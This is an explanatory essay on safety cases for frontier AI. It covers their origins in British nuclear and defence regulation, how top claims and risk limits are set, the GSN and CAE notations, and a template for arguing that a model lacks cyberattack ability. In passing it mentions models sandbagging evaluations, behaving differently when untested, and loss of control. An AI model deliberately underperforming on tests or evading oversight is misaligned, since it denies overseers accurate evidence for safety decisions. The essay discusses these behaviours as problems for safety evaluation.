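# Assurance cases for frontier AI: safety arguments backed by documents

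## What assurance cases and accreditation dossiers are

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as security or reliability, in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, the argument is usually called a safety case. British nuclear operators have written safety cases for about sixty years, and developers of the most capable AI models have recently adopted the idea. An accreditation dossier serves a similar purpose for an institution such as a college. An outside body publishes a list of standards, and the institution responds to each with a written narrative and supporting documents.

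### Claim, argument and evidence

Assurance cases and accreditation dossiers have the same three parts. A claim is a statement that may be true or false. Evidence is material that a reader can inspect, such as test results, design records or meeting minutes. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, if accurate, supports the claim.

Suppose a father bakes a cake for a school sale, and the mother of a boy with a peanut allergy asks whether her son can eat it. The father says the cake is free of peanut and hands her a folder containing the recipe, a few supermarket receipts, photographs of some ingredient labels and his certificate from a food hygiene course. Even if every document is genuine, she still knows very little. She has to work out whether the labels cover every ingredient in the recipe and whether the course dealt with allergens. She has to construct the argument herself,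 and another parent with the same folder might construct a different one.

Suppose he keeps the folder and gives her only the reasoning. He tells her that peanut could get into the cake through either the ingredients or the equipment, that none of the ingredients contains peanut, and that he washed the equipment, so the cake is free of peanut. The reasoning is fine, but she can't check any of the claims, so she has to rely on his memory.

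With the argument and the documents side by side, she can see where the case is weak. "The cake is free of peanut" is the top claim, the single statement that the whole case has to establish. The statements about ingredients and equipment are subclaims, narrower statements that help to support it. The labels are evidence for the ingredients subclaim, and she can check them against the recipe to see if any are missing. He has only his word to support the equipment subclaim. The hygiene certificate may support neither. Once she sees on paper the two ways peanut could get into the cake, she may think of another that he left out, which is that his cake will sit next to somebody's peanut brownies on the day.

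The two may also disagree about what "free of peanut" means if the flour packet warns of possible traces. They would then be disagreeing about the standard, the test that a claim must pass, and the baker could not settle that with more documents.

### What counts as a safety case

The usual definition of a safety case comes from British defence procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

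The same document defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. A safe system can therefore still contain a hazard (a potential source of harm), as long as the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, is low enough. The words about application and environment limit the claim to a particular use and setting. For example, an AI model that is safe for a company's own staff to use may not be safe to give to everyone.

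The ministry also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises it. Its guidance for project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), accepts many kinds of evidence, including expert judgement, and lets teams store it in different places as long as others can trace it. So someone who asks to see the safety case may well get only the summary. Under the guidance, teams start the safety case at the concept stage and report on it before user trials, production and entry into service.

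*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the top claim must concern an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". "The design follows the rules" and "we tested it with the latest methods" might serve as subclaims, but not as the top claim. The paper also notes that the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so whoever writes the case must persuade them otherwise.

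### From nuclear plants to infusion pumps

In 1957 one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Parliament passed that Act in 1959 and replaced it with the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Section 1 of the new Act confined reactors to licensed sites, with exceptions for the state's Atomic Energy Authority and for reactors that power vehicles and ships. The licensing scheme came with a requirement to produce a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) and *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) both date the formal start of the method to 1965. The second paper reviewed the method's use in six British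 industries, and most of the following history comes from it.

Safety cases became a requirement for offshore oil after the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. Regulations of 1994 required them for the railways. Accidents at King's Cross and Clapham had already changed how railway companies assessed risk, and privatisation was dividing the network among separate firms that had to convince one another they were safe. In 1996, the second issue of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard made safety cases an essential part of buying defence equipment.

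Medicine was late to adopt assurance cases and uses them only in some areas. Between 2005 and 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. In its 2014 guidance, the agency asked pump manufacturers for an assurance case. It had no experience with the method and limited the request to these pumps. In England, the body in charge of health service information systems began to require a "clinical safety case" for health software, modelled on the defence standard.

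All this reflected a change in how British regulators worked. Under the older, prescriptive approach, the regulator set technical requirements and the company showed that it had met them. Critics thought this encouraged paperwork without much understanding of the risks, and could hold back industries where technology changes quickly. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show that it has met it, using whatever argument suits its own system.

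A safety argument can be written before the system is built. When Britain's electricity board was considering an American reactor design, a public inquiry opened in 1983 and ran for almost two years, working largely from a safety case for a plant that had not yet been built.

### How a dossier differs

The writer of a safety case chooses how to break down the top claim, whereas in a dossier the accreditor has already broken it down. The Higher Learning Commission (HLC), an American accreditor, explains in *Assurance Review* that a college seeking accreditation writes an "Assurance Argument" that addresses each of HLC's criteria in turn and links it to an "Evidence File".

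This decides who has to defend the breakdown. A college only has to meet the criteria, and the accreditor has to justify that they add up to a good college. Whoever writes a safety case must support each subclaim and also show that the subclaims together are enough and that no hazard has been overlooked. If the school had issued a form with one box for ingredients and one for equipment, the baker could have filled in both correctly and the brownies would still have been on the table.

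Dossiers are easier to judge, though, because a reviewer who has read twenty answers to the same standard can recognize a weak one. Sujan and colleagues point out that safety cases vary so much in their arguments, evidence and acceptance criteria that regulators struggle to build the expertise to assess them.

In practice people mix assurance cases and accreditation dossiers. For example, the ASEMS guidance in effect puts a small dossier inside every defence safety case. It lists nine things the case should show as a minimum, including that the staff in key roles were competent and that the project has met all its contractual safety requirements.

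### Why frontier AI is hard to document

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The company that trains a model (the developer) usually writes its safety documents, and developers start from a worse position than aircraft engine makers.

Engineers choose the parts of an engine for known purposes. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests without a crash are only one step in the argument. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, trains a very large neural network on data and then tests it to find out what it can do. No one specified in advance how good it should be at, say, finding software flaws or explaining virology, so the developer has no specification to check it against and must get much of the evidence from tests after training.

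Those tests can miss things. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 paper in which the AI company Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and counts of refusals may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user rewords it several times. It might also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists among the areas that need more research. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. Such misses weaken this kind of argument most, because its main evidence is that testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it.

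Developers also have few agreed standards to follow, as OpenAI's recent calls for them suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* that international standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". At the end of November, it proposed common benchmarks for whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

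### What developers publish

Developers publish a good deal about safety, but little of it is a safety case. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card describes the tests, results and safeguards for a particular model. In a risk report, the developer argues for an assessment of the risk from its models, but it need not claim that they stay within a limit set beforehand. Some companies divide the material differently. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would publish one report on capabilities and another on safeguards with each new model (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

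The table illustrates the differences with the sort of sentence a developer would write in each. Model M is a fictional frontier model, and the details about it are also invented.

| Document | What it covers | A typical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All the developer's models | "Any model above our biology threshold needs extra safeguards before release." |
| System card | One model | "Model M scored 41% on our virology test." |
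| Risk report | The risk from the developer's models | "We think Model M is unlikely to help a novice make a pathogen, for these reasons." |
| Safety case | One system in one setting, against a stated limit | "With these safeguards, the public release of Model M keeps this risk below our limit, for these reasons." |

The invented 41% could appear in both the system card and the safety case. The card gives the figure without an argument, so readers must decide for themselves whether it is reassuring. In the safety case, the author must explain why 41% is low enough. A risk report is closer to a safety case because it contains an argument, but its author can conclude that the risk is moderate and the evidence thin. A safety case with that conclusion would have failed to establish its top claim.

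Buhl and colleagues say that a developer who bases a safety case on Model M's compliance with the company's framework must also justify the framework, for example by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way. Without that justification, the document is much closer to a dossier, with the developer acting as its own accreditor.

### The idea reaches AI policy

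Makers of autonomous vehicles were already using safety cases when the idea entered the debate about frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that developers give a structured rationale for believing that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It sorted the possible arguments into four families. A developer might argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have earned credibility. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases in their decisions. The British government's AI Security Institute also adopted safety cases as a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have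 since added them to their safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues, specialists from the older industries, object that AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice. They say the AI literature tends to focus on whether a finished model is safe to release, while an established safety case starts with the design and is maintained until the system is scrapped. They add that if none of the older techniques carry over, the record of safety cases in nuclear power or aviation gives no reason to use safety cases for AI. This criticism seems right. It applies most to Clymer and colleagues, who chose to concentrate on deployment decisions, and less to Buhl and colleagues, who briefly mention that some industries write the case before the system exists and keep it up to date afterwards.

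In September 2026, OpenAI was still calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them. Much of the testing that would support a safety case still happens inside the companies, and developers have yet to agree on what a sufficient safety case must contain.

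## Choosing the safety claim and the standard it must meet

"Model M is safe" is a poor top claim because people who agree on every fact about Model M can still disagree about whether it is safe if they define "safe" differently. A usable claim names the system, the setting, the period, the harms it covers and the acceptable level of risk. Researchers are still unsure how best to do this for frontier AI. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) lists the wording of the top claim among the field's open problems.

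### Making the claim precise

The system usually includes more than the model. Model M's developer will probably release several versions under one name, and it will surround each with filters, monitoring software and people who review what the filters flag. Clymer and colleagues count all of this as part of the system. If Model M's safety depends on a filter, the developer has to include the filter in the claim and can no longer rely on the same case after removing it.

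The setting covers who can use the model and how. Customers might reach Model M only through the developer's servers, or they might download its weights, the numbers from training that are needed to run it. Once people have the weights, they can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to state which later changes the case covers. Their sample case covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software people build around a model, after which the developer must write a new case. If the developer excludes a use, such as medical diagnosis, it may also have to explain how it will prevent that use.

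A limit of 1 in 1,000 means little without a period. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1 in 200 over five years. Clymer and colleagues attach their limit to a "deployment window", and regulators would have to reassess the system before the developer could extend the window. But a developer could exploit short windows by replacing Model M every month. If each version had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster during its month, every safety case would pass and the risk over the year would be about 1.2%. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, guards against this kind of splitting by expecting companies to assess the "full picture" rather than a single hazard, site or period.

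With those gaps filled, the claim about Model M might read as follows (every detail is invented):

> During 2027, the public release of Model M version 1.2 through the developer's own servers, with the safeguards described in the evidence file, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm. Severe harm means a single incident that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage, and that would probably not have happened without Model M.

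The claim is testable in the modest sense that people can now say what would count against it. If someone showed that users could switch off the main filter, the developer couldn't reply that it had meant something else by "safe". Just waiting a year wouldn't test the claim, because a year without a disaster is likely whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

### Which harms count

The same evidence can lead to different conclusions about safety under different definitions of harm. OpenAI, for instance, uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risks that the company considers most serious. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks that laws in California and the European Union require the company to manage, and it sets a much lower threshold for harm.

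| Source | People harmed | Damage | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (as examples) | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars | None given |
| Buhl and colleagues (as examples) | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic or environmental | Serious disruption of the social and political order |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
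| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident | Includes election interference and loss of control |

Suppose criminals use Model M to shut down a payments network, causing $5 billion of damage and no deaths. This is a catastrophe by Clymer and colleagues' figures, and it meets the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is well below the thresholds in the other two definitions and in the one invented for Model M's claim. So the developer could truthfully report that the risk of severe harm was below its limit while expecting such an attack every few years.

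Buhl and colleagues set a higher bar for deaths and damage than Clymer and colleagues, but cover more kinds of harm. By their standard, a manipulation campaign that wrecked a national election could count as catastrophic even if nobody died. They also note that a safety case may have to address the diffuse effects of millions of people using a system, which no single incident would reveal. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit that framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI covers manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but calls its approach exploratory.

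The definition must also specify when to attribute a harm to the model. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe only if it would have been unlikely without the AI system's direct involvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires only that the model "materially" contributed. If a gang would have carried out its attack anyway, but Model M halved the time it took, the attack might count under OpenAI's test but not under Clymer and colleagues'.

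### Absolute risk limits

Model M's claim uses an absolute limit on the probability of harm. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the deployment window as an example, and Buhl and colleagues give 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Both figures are only illustrations, and the harms are not quite the same, but if the window lasts a year, the figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

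An absolute limit doesn't loosen because safeguards are expensive or because a competitor has released something worse, and a developer can divide it among different hazards. But somebody has to estimate the probability of a disaster, and if that kind of disaster has never happened and nobody has used the model before, the estimate may be little better than a guess. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use looser, qualitative standards or indirect measures, and to move towards direct measurement of risk as methods improve.

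With a single limit, Model M's claim also treats all harms above the bar alike, whether 1,000 deaths or the end of human civilisation. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes and cite aviation, where the international regulator sorts risks into a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Model M's developer could add a second claim, with a far lower limit, for the worst outcomes.

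### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law mostly relies on a different standard. Companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The judges considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. They weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could refuse to act only by showing that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

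HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, illustrates this with two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extra monitoring team for Model M would cost $3 million a year and cut the annual probability of severe harm by 0.0001, and that the developer values avoiding the harm at $10 billion. The expected benefit is 0.0001 × $10 billion, or $1 million a year. Under an ordinary comparison, the developer could decide not to hire the team, because it would cost three times its expected benefit. Under ALARP, the developer must hire the team unless it can show that a cost three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.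 HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but it holds that the greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be before a measure can be rejected.

Some of HSE's other rules would matter a good deal for AI companies. A company can't argue that it is unable to afford a measure, because HSE ignores the firm's size and finances when it judges the measure. It also can't defend a practice on the grounds that everyone else in the industry does the same, because a universal practice may still be a bad one. But a safeguard doesn't become compulsory just because a few cautious firms have adopted it.

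ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous system could pass if every remaining safeguard were ruinously expensive. Safety engineers therefore tend to combine it with fixed limits. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers usually divide risk into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the company has made them as low as reasonably practicable.

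In most workplaces, inspectors apply ALARP by comparing a company's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have little good practice to compare with, so HSE expects the company to follow whatever good practice exists and then work out from first principles whether it should do more. For Model M, that means estimating how much risk each further safeguard would remove, which could be as hard as estimating the total risk. But common sense is often enough to see that a cheap safeguard is worth having. In frontier AI, ALARP is probably most useful for catching cheap safeguards that a developer left out after meeting its numerical limit.

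### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, and the developer tests whether its model has it. In the *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

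Developers like thresholds because they can test for an ability before release without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But an ability is only an indirect measure of risk, since the same model is more dangerous when the whole public can use it than when only fifty vetted researchers can. A threshold also often postpones the choice of standard. Once a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, the company requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient. If Model M reached the threshold, its developer would still need one of the other standards to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

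A claim based on a threshold should also specify whether it still holds when test results are inconclusive. "Our tests did not show that Model M has reached the Critical level" is much weaker than "our tests rule out that it has". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. The assessment was preliminary, but OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A developer that required proof of danger before acting could have continued that work.

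The claim should also state which version of the threshold it uses, because "below the High threshold" could mean something different in the next edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The same month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Comparison with what is already available

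A developer can also argue that its system makes things no worse than they are now. Makers of self-driving cars, Buhl and colleagues note, commonly aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The *Preparedness Framework* also uses a comparison. A model reaches its High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

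The case for comparison is that it focuses on what the decision would change. If a novice could learn just as much from a library, withholding Model M would achieve little. For self-driving cars, there is also plenty of data on the alternative, human drivers, because they crash every day.

The baseline matters a great deal, however. If five developers release models one after another, each 10% more dangerous than the last, each developer can say that its model is only slightly worse than what is already available, but by the fifth release the danger has risen by 61%. A baseline fixed at a date such as 2021 prevents this drift, though it becomes less realistic as the world changes.

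OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Those conditions limit how far its requirements can fall, but two companies that each trusted its own judgement of "more protective" could still keep lowering their requirements in response to each other.

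### Why safety cases grew up under goal-setting regulation

Safety cases spread in Britain as regulators moved from prescribing measures to setting goals. For AI, a prescriptive rule might require every developer to run a particular test and wait thirty days before release. An inspector can check both without hearing any argument about safety. A goal-setting rule might require the developer to keep the risk of severe harm below 1 in 1,000 a year. The inspector can't directly observe whether the developer has complied, so the developer has to write a safety case.

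ALARP works the same way. HSE says the standard lets it set goals and leave companies free to choose their methods, but that it also requires more judgement from everyone.

Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches for frontier AI and mostly favour goals. Rules go out of date quickly in such a fast-changing field, and they give developers no reason to invent better safeguards. Developers also know more about their systems than any regulator does, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to read each case properly. Goals also have drawbacks. Outsiders can check a short public rule more easily than a long and partly secret safety case, and a regulator who relies on judgement may be inconsistent or too friendly to the industry. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn good practices into rules for older types of model as the frontier advances.

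Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend turning guidelines into "hard standards" wherever possible. Feakins and colleagues object that this undermines the flexibility that safety cases are meant to provide. Their objection is reasonable for novel risks, but HSE itself probably makes most of its judgements by comparing companies with established good practice. A company that wants to do something else must show that its method is at least as effective. HSE adds that industries that need safety cases are the least likely to have good practice covering every risk. Rules and safety cases can therefore coexist, with the argument concentrated on risks for which nobody yet knows what the rule should be.

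### Dividing Model M's limit

Model M's developer has promised to keep the probability of severe harm below 1 in 1,000 over the year. To make this manageable, it identifies four routes to severe harm and gives each a share of the limit. All the figures are invented.

| Route to severe harm | Maximum annual probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 0.0004 |
| Biological or chemical misuse | 0.0003 |
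| Loss of control over the model | 0.0002 |
| Accidental failure in a critical system | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.001 |

These shares are ceilings, not estimates. The developer gives cyber misuse the largest share because it expects that risk to be the hardest to reduce, but it still has to show that the actual risk is below 0.0004. It could have divided the limit differently. If the biological risk later turned out to be 0.0001, the developer could move the spare 0.0002 to cyber misuse, but it should say so. Otherwise a reader might suspect that it chose the shares to fit the results.

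The shares can be added up even if the four routes are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster here is 0.00099965, slightly below the limit, because the sum counts years with two disasters twice. If the disasters tend to happen together, the chance is even lower.

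Connections between the routes can still make the individual figures wrong. Suppose the developer estimated the cyber risk assuming that its monitoring software was working, but there is a 1% chance of the software failing unnoticed for the year, and a failure would bring a 5% chance of severe cyber harm. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, more than the whole cyber share. The same failure might raise the biological risk too. Each figure has to account for years with such failures as well as normal ones, and all four must use the same period and the same definition of severe harm.

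The division also assumes that the list of routes is complete. Suppose the developer forgot that someone might steal Model M's weights and run the model without any safeguards, and that this has a 0.0005 chance of leading to severe harm in the year. The total could then be as high as 0.0015, above the limit of 0.001. The top claim could therefore be false even if every subclaim about the original four routes were true and well supported, and more testing on those routes wouldn't help. Clymer and colleagues treat the security of the weights as an assumption that the developer must justify before analysing how the model behaves. Unexamined assumptions are a good place to look for missing routes.

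The developer could reserve 0.0002 for routes nobody has thought of and shrink the other shares to match. That is more honest than treating the list as complete, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that the unknown routes fit within 0.0002. Clymer and colleagues accept that the people a developer hires to look for ways of causing harm will inevitably miss some. They think the developer must instead argue that these people search well enough compared with the people or AI systems that might try to cause harm.

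## Building the argument from claim to evidence

Model M's developer has a top claim and a risk ceiling for each of four routes to severe harm, but it hasn't yet given reason to believe that the risks are below those ceilings. To do that, it lists the hazards, breaks the top claim into subclaims, explains why the subclaims together are enough to support it, records its assumptions, and attaches evidence to the lowest claims. People rarely complete these steps in order, because they often find that a document they need as evidence is missing and have to go back and break up the claim differently.

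### Listing the hazards

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a hazardous event, which is an event that can cause harm. Model M's skill at finding software flaws is a hazard, and a gang using that skill to break into a hospital's network is a hazardous event. The developer needs to consider the hazard to identify possible changes to the model, and the event to work out which attackers and targets to test for.

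Engineers also have methods that make the list depend less on who compiles it. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, they ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they map who or what controls each part of the system and look for instructions that would be unsafe even if nothing had broken. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, suggest both methods to AI developers. System-Theoretic Process Analysis probably suits AI better, because Model M could do a lot of harm while working exactly as its developer built it.

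The developer keeps the results in a hazard log, which can also record who has to do what about each hazard. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order of preference, in which the developer removes a hazard if it can and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. Someone with the authority then decides whether to accept the residual risk. Listing hazards before training gives the developer more options, because dangerous material can still be left out of the training data.

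### From one claim to several

Goemans and colleagues mostly get from a broad claim to narrower ones in two ways. In a decomposition, the author splits a claim into parts, as Model M's developer did by dividing severe harm into four routes. In a substitution, the author replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to check. For example, "Model M is bad at finding flaws in real software" might become "Model M does badly on our test of finding flaws".

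Either step can fail, so the author adds a side-claim, a statement that must be true for the step to work. For the substitution, the side-claim is that the test represents real software well enough. For a decomposition of the overall risk, the side-claim is that the list includes every major kind of risk and that risks that are acceptable one by one are still acceptable together.

Sometimes logic alone can show that a list is complete. The father who baked the cake split his claim into ingredients and equipment and forgot about the peanut brownies on the next plate. If he had asked how peanut could get into the cake before, during or after baking, he would have covered every possibility, and "after" might have made him think of the sale table. But a complete split may still not help much. Dividing risks into "risks we have thought of" and "risks we haven't" covers every risk, but it leaves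 the developer needing evidence about risks it hasn't thought of.

Otherwise the author must defend the list itself, using records of past incidents, outside experts' analyses and searches by people motivated to find gaps. These never make it certain that the list is complete, and Goemans and colleagues think this uncertainty may be the central difficulty for frontier AI safety cases.

### Assumptions and evidence

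An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without supporting it. Model M's developer might assume that attackers can't alter the logs from its main filter. Every case needs some assumptions, but the author should write them down so that readers can challenge them and somebody can notice if they stop being true.

The author breaks claims down until a document could settle each lowest-level claim. A sound test log, for example, could show that Model M scored below a stated mark on a particular set of tasks, but no document could directly show that Model M is useless to hackers. Other claims may need a mathematical proof, a record of a decision, an expert's opinion or an independent review.

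### Two notations

Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram, because it's easy to skip a step in prose without noticing. Researchers at the University of York developed one common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has fewer symbols, and Goemans and colleagues chose it to make their paper easier for newcomers.

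GSN has six kinds of element. The table shows all six in an invented fragment of Model M's case, where the claim is that the main filter checks everything customers send to the model.

| GSN element | Its job | In the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The main filter checks every request to Model M. |
| Context | Gives a definition or limit | "Request" means anything a customer sends through the developer's servers in 2027. |
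| Strategy | Explains how the author divides a goal | Argue separately for the website and for the interface that other companies' software uses. |
| Justification | Gives a reason for a goal or strategy | Different teams run the two, using different code. |
| Assumption | States something the author takes as true | There is no third way in. |
| Solution | Points to evidence | Traffic logs for the website and the interface. |

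The strategy leads to two smaller goals, one for the website and one for the interface, each supported by its own traffic log. One kind of arrow runs from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and the other kind attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications. An author can mark a goal as undeveloped to show that its support is still to come.

CAE has only three kinds of element. Claims and evidence have their ordinary meanings, and an argument is the rule that takes the reader from one to the other. The same fragment looks like this:

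| CAE element | In the fragment |
|---|---|
| Claim | During 2027, the main filter checks every request that customers send to Model M through the developer's servers. |
| Argument | Requests arrive only through the website or the interface, so if the filter checks all the requests from both, it checks every request. |
| Subclaim and evidence | The filter checks every request from the website. Evidence: website traffic log. |
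| Subclaim and evidence | The filter checks every request from the interface. Evidence: interface traffic log. |
| Side-claim | There is no third way in. Evidence: none yet. |

In the GSN version, "there is no third way in" is an assumption, which a busy reader may accept without question. In the CAE version, it is a side-claim that visibly lacks evidence. The developer might then look for other ways in and discover that its staff have a test page that skips the filter, and that a few customers have found it. But neither notation guarantees a careful argument. A GSN author could have made the same statement a goal and looked for evidence, and Goemans and colleagues leave several of their side-claims unsupported.

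### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

Either notation can express any of the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described. The developer of Model M can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question even with every safeguard removed, that safeguards such as filters and account checks prevent that harm, or that the model is trustworthy.

An inability argument is the simplest of these. If the model lacks dangerous capabilities, it matters little who gets past the filter or steals the weights. But the argument fails once the model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The developer must then show how well its safeguards withstand determined attackers, or how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Both are harder to establish than whether the model can solve a set of problems.

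### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) published their template in November 2024. It uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) to set out how a developer could argue that a model's abilities are too limited to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

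The template first splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques already seen in practice, and novel ones, which don't. Every attack falls into one of these groups by definition. The developer can list and test conventional attacks, but the template relies on monitoring after release for novel ones, because the developer can't test for an attack that nobody has imagined.

For conventional attacks, the developer starts with risk models, each of which names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the paper's example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The AI fails the test if it raises the analyst's ability to or above that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three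 years of professional experience.

The developer should test at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This is sensible as long as tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, which isn't always true.

The developer can't have a data analyst attack a real power station, so it needs proxy tasks that it can run safely and that should predict performance in a real attack. The template uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver retrieves a hidden piece of text from a target system. They are easy to mark because the solver either retrieves the text or doesn't. Separate sets of challenges test finding flaws and exploiting them.

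To set the pass mark, the developer has to know how well people do without the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that non-experts using only internet search solve 12% of the challenges and apprentices solve 35%. If non-experts with Model M solve 20%, the model has helped them but has not raised them to the apprentices' level. If they solve 38%, the inability claim fails. The developer must also support the side-claims that the challenges resemble real attacks and that the pass mark is set correctly. That may be difficult, since volunteers in an experiment don't have a criminal's motives or constraints.

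The next step is to set up the tests. Volunteers can work with the model through a chat window, or the model can work as an agent, with or without some human guidance. Experiments with volunteers are expensive, but they show directly whether the model helps people. Tests of agents matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

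Finally, the developer reports the results and argues that the testers brought out the model's full capability. Poor prompts or tools might have hidden some of it, so the template calls for testers to keep improving both, and to give the model extra training, until the gains become small. Independent reviewers should see the transcripts. The model might also have underperformed on purpose. Goemans and colleagues think extra training on examples of successful solutions would usually expose this, though they accept that it might not if the examples are poor.

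### Models outgrow the template

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described autonomous attacks by AI as speculative. Since then, AISI has measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

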